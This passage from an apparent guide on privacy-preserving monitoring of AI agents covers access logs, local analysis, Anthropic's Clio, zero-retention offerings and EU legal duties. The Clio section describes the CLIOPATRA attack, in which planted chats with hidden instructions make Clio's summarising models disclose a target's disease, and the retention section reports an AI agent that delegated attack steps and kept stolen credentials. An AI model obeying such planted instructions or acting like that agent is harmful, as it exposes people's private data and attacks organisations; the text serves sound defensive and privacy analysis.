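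**Restricted access** means that only named reviewers can open traces, each through their own account rather than a shared password, and that the system logs every opening. In the NS Cards case, CNIL considered a complaint that developers shared access to the customer database, but found no breach because the only two people with access had separate accounts. Access logs deter snooping only if somebody outside the review team reads them. They also don't reduce authorised reading, which affects mostly innocent people when most alerts are false. Reducing false alarms therefore protects privacy as well as saving reviewers' time.

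Operators can avoid sharing traces with another company by analysing them on their own machines. Hugging Face did this when it analysed the July intrusion into its systems, and neither the attackers' data nor the credentials referenced in that data left the company's environment.

Local analysis can protect privacy even when a provider promises not to keep anything. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos sent nearly two million bait prompts to AI services and found three breached providers. Someone tested cloud keys stolen from the prompts within hours. McDaniel's employer sells tools for protecting such secrets, so the conclusion suits it, but bait credentials are a sound way to detect a leak. Local analysis still requires the operator to run and secure a capable model, and it doesn't stop Maria's employer from reading everything about her.

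### Clio and the limits of aggregate analysis

Anthropic's Clio system looks for patterns across many conversations without anyone reading them individually (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. A model describes each remaining group, and a final check removes any description that contains private information.

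In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, Clio identified the correct category 94% of the time. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups.

Anthropic uses a different version to catch misuse. Enforcement requires knowing who did what, so Tamkin and colleagues had to remove the minimum group size and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. This version found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, although no single conversation broke the rules. An operator could use a similar method to find many agents writing to the same message board.

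Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is much worse at finding single events. A single false police tip, for example, doesn't form a group. Mistakes are also hard to notice when nobody can read the underlying text. In Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), some questions that worked on a public dataset produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations.

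The privacy protections can fail under attack. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio with synthetic medical chats mixed into real public ones. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the person's disease. The attacker submits chats that mention those details and contain hidden instructions telling Clio's models to repeat the contents of similar chats.

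If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker submits 49 copies of a chat containing planted instructions. Clio discards the group unless the target's chat joins it and brings it to 50. Any description Clio keeps is therefore likely to include the target, and the instructions make it disclose the target's disease. The attack recovered the medical history from up to 65% of chats, with almost no wrong answers.

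The attack succeeded less often when Clio analysed more conversations, so 65% is not an estimate of the success rate on the live system. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned how feasible the attack would be. Outside auditors of Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider a malicious researcher who plants chats in the data for their own study. Agent traces may be easier to poison than chats because they include web pages and emails that strangers wrote, so an attacker might not need an account.

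### Customers whose contracts forbid retention

Banks, hospitals and law firms often require zero data retention, which means the model provider deletes prompts and responses after processing each request. The provider can still check each request as it arrives, but it can't connect harmless-looking requests sent on different days.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, gives an example of what this misses: in an operation against about 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Anthropic therefore introduced 30-day data retention with Claude Fable 5, but many regulated customers could not accept this requirement. Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed similar compromises.

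Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which entered public beta in November 2026, lets customers keep the text in their own cloud storage under their own encryption keys. Automated systems search it for patterns across sessions and accounts. Alerts go to the customer and contain no prompts or responses, and no Anthropic employee reads the text. Customers pay their cloud provider for the storage, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Until the system was ready, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1, presumably without this kind of monitoring.

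OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI sees only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account. This matters if the customer is misusing the model, since an alert sent only to that customer would achieve little.

Both systems still retain the text, but in a different place. A law firm that has promised its clients not to keep their documents would break that promise by using customer-held storage. As with any other log, agents must not be able to access this storage. Neither company gives error rates in these announcements, and a provider that can't read flagged sessions will find it harder to learn which flags were wrong.

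Providers can still keep some data under a zero-retention agreement. Anthropic, for example, keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI lists its agents interface as ineligible for zero retention, and data that an agent sends to an outside tool falls under that tool's own policy. An operator should therefore check the retention terms of every service the agent uses, not just the contract for the model.

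### Legal duties in both directions

In the EU, the GDPR requires operators to collect only the personal data their purpose needs and to keep it no longer than necessary. They must also carry out an impact assessment before any processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. European regulators' guidance lists systematic monitoring and data about employees as signs of high risk, and two signs are usually enough to require an assessment. Monitoring the agents that office staff use will often involve both. The assessment should explain why a less intrusive monitor wouldn't work, which is easier if the operator has tested one that uses only metadata.

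Workplace law also limits monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. The court asked whether he had received advance notice of the monitoring and its extent, and whether the employer could have used less intrusive means. In Germany, works councils have a say in introducing technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour. A company that records agents' prompts should tell staff beforehand and not let managers use the traces to rate staff's work.

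The EU AI Act requires record-keeping mainly for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These systems must be able to record events automatically. An organisation using one must monitor its operation and keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. The Act doesn't generally require those logs to contain full prompts. Most shop-support and coding agents aren't high-risk, so their operators can't cite this duty as a reason to store everything.

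A monitor can become high-risk if its purpose changes. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A score that measures whether Maria's agent has been hijacked probably falls outside that description, but using it to judge how well Maria works would bring it much closer to fitting.

The AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as recruitment, until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so operators need to check the Act's current text to see which date applies. The GDPR applies in either case, as do the Act's duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which have included tracking and reporting serious incidents since August 2025.

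Where both sets of duties apply, an operator can set different deletion deadlines for events and content. The shop could keep the tool names, times and coded addresses from Maria's session for six months, and delete the emails and attachments after 30 days unless the session is under investigation. If the shop discovered an incident in the third month, it would still have a record of what the agent did, but not of what it read or wrote.
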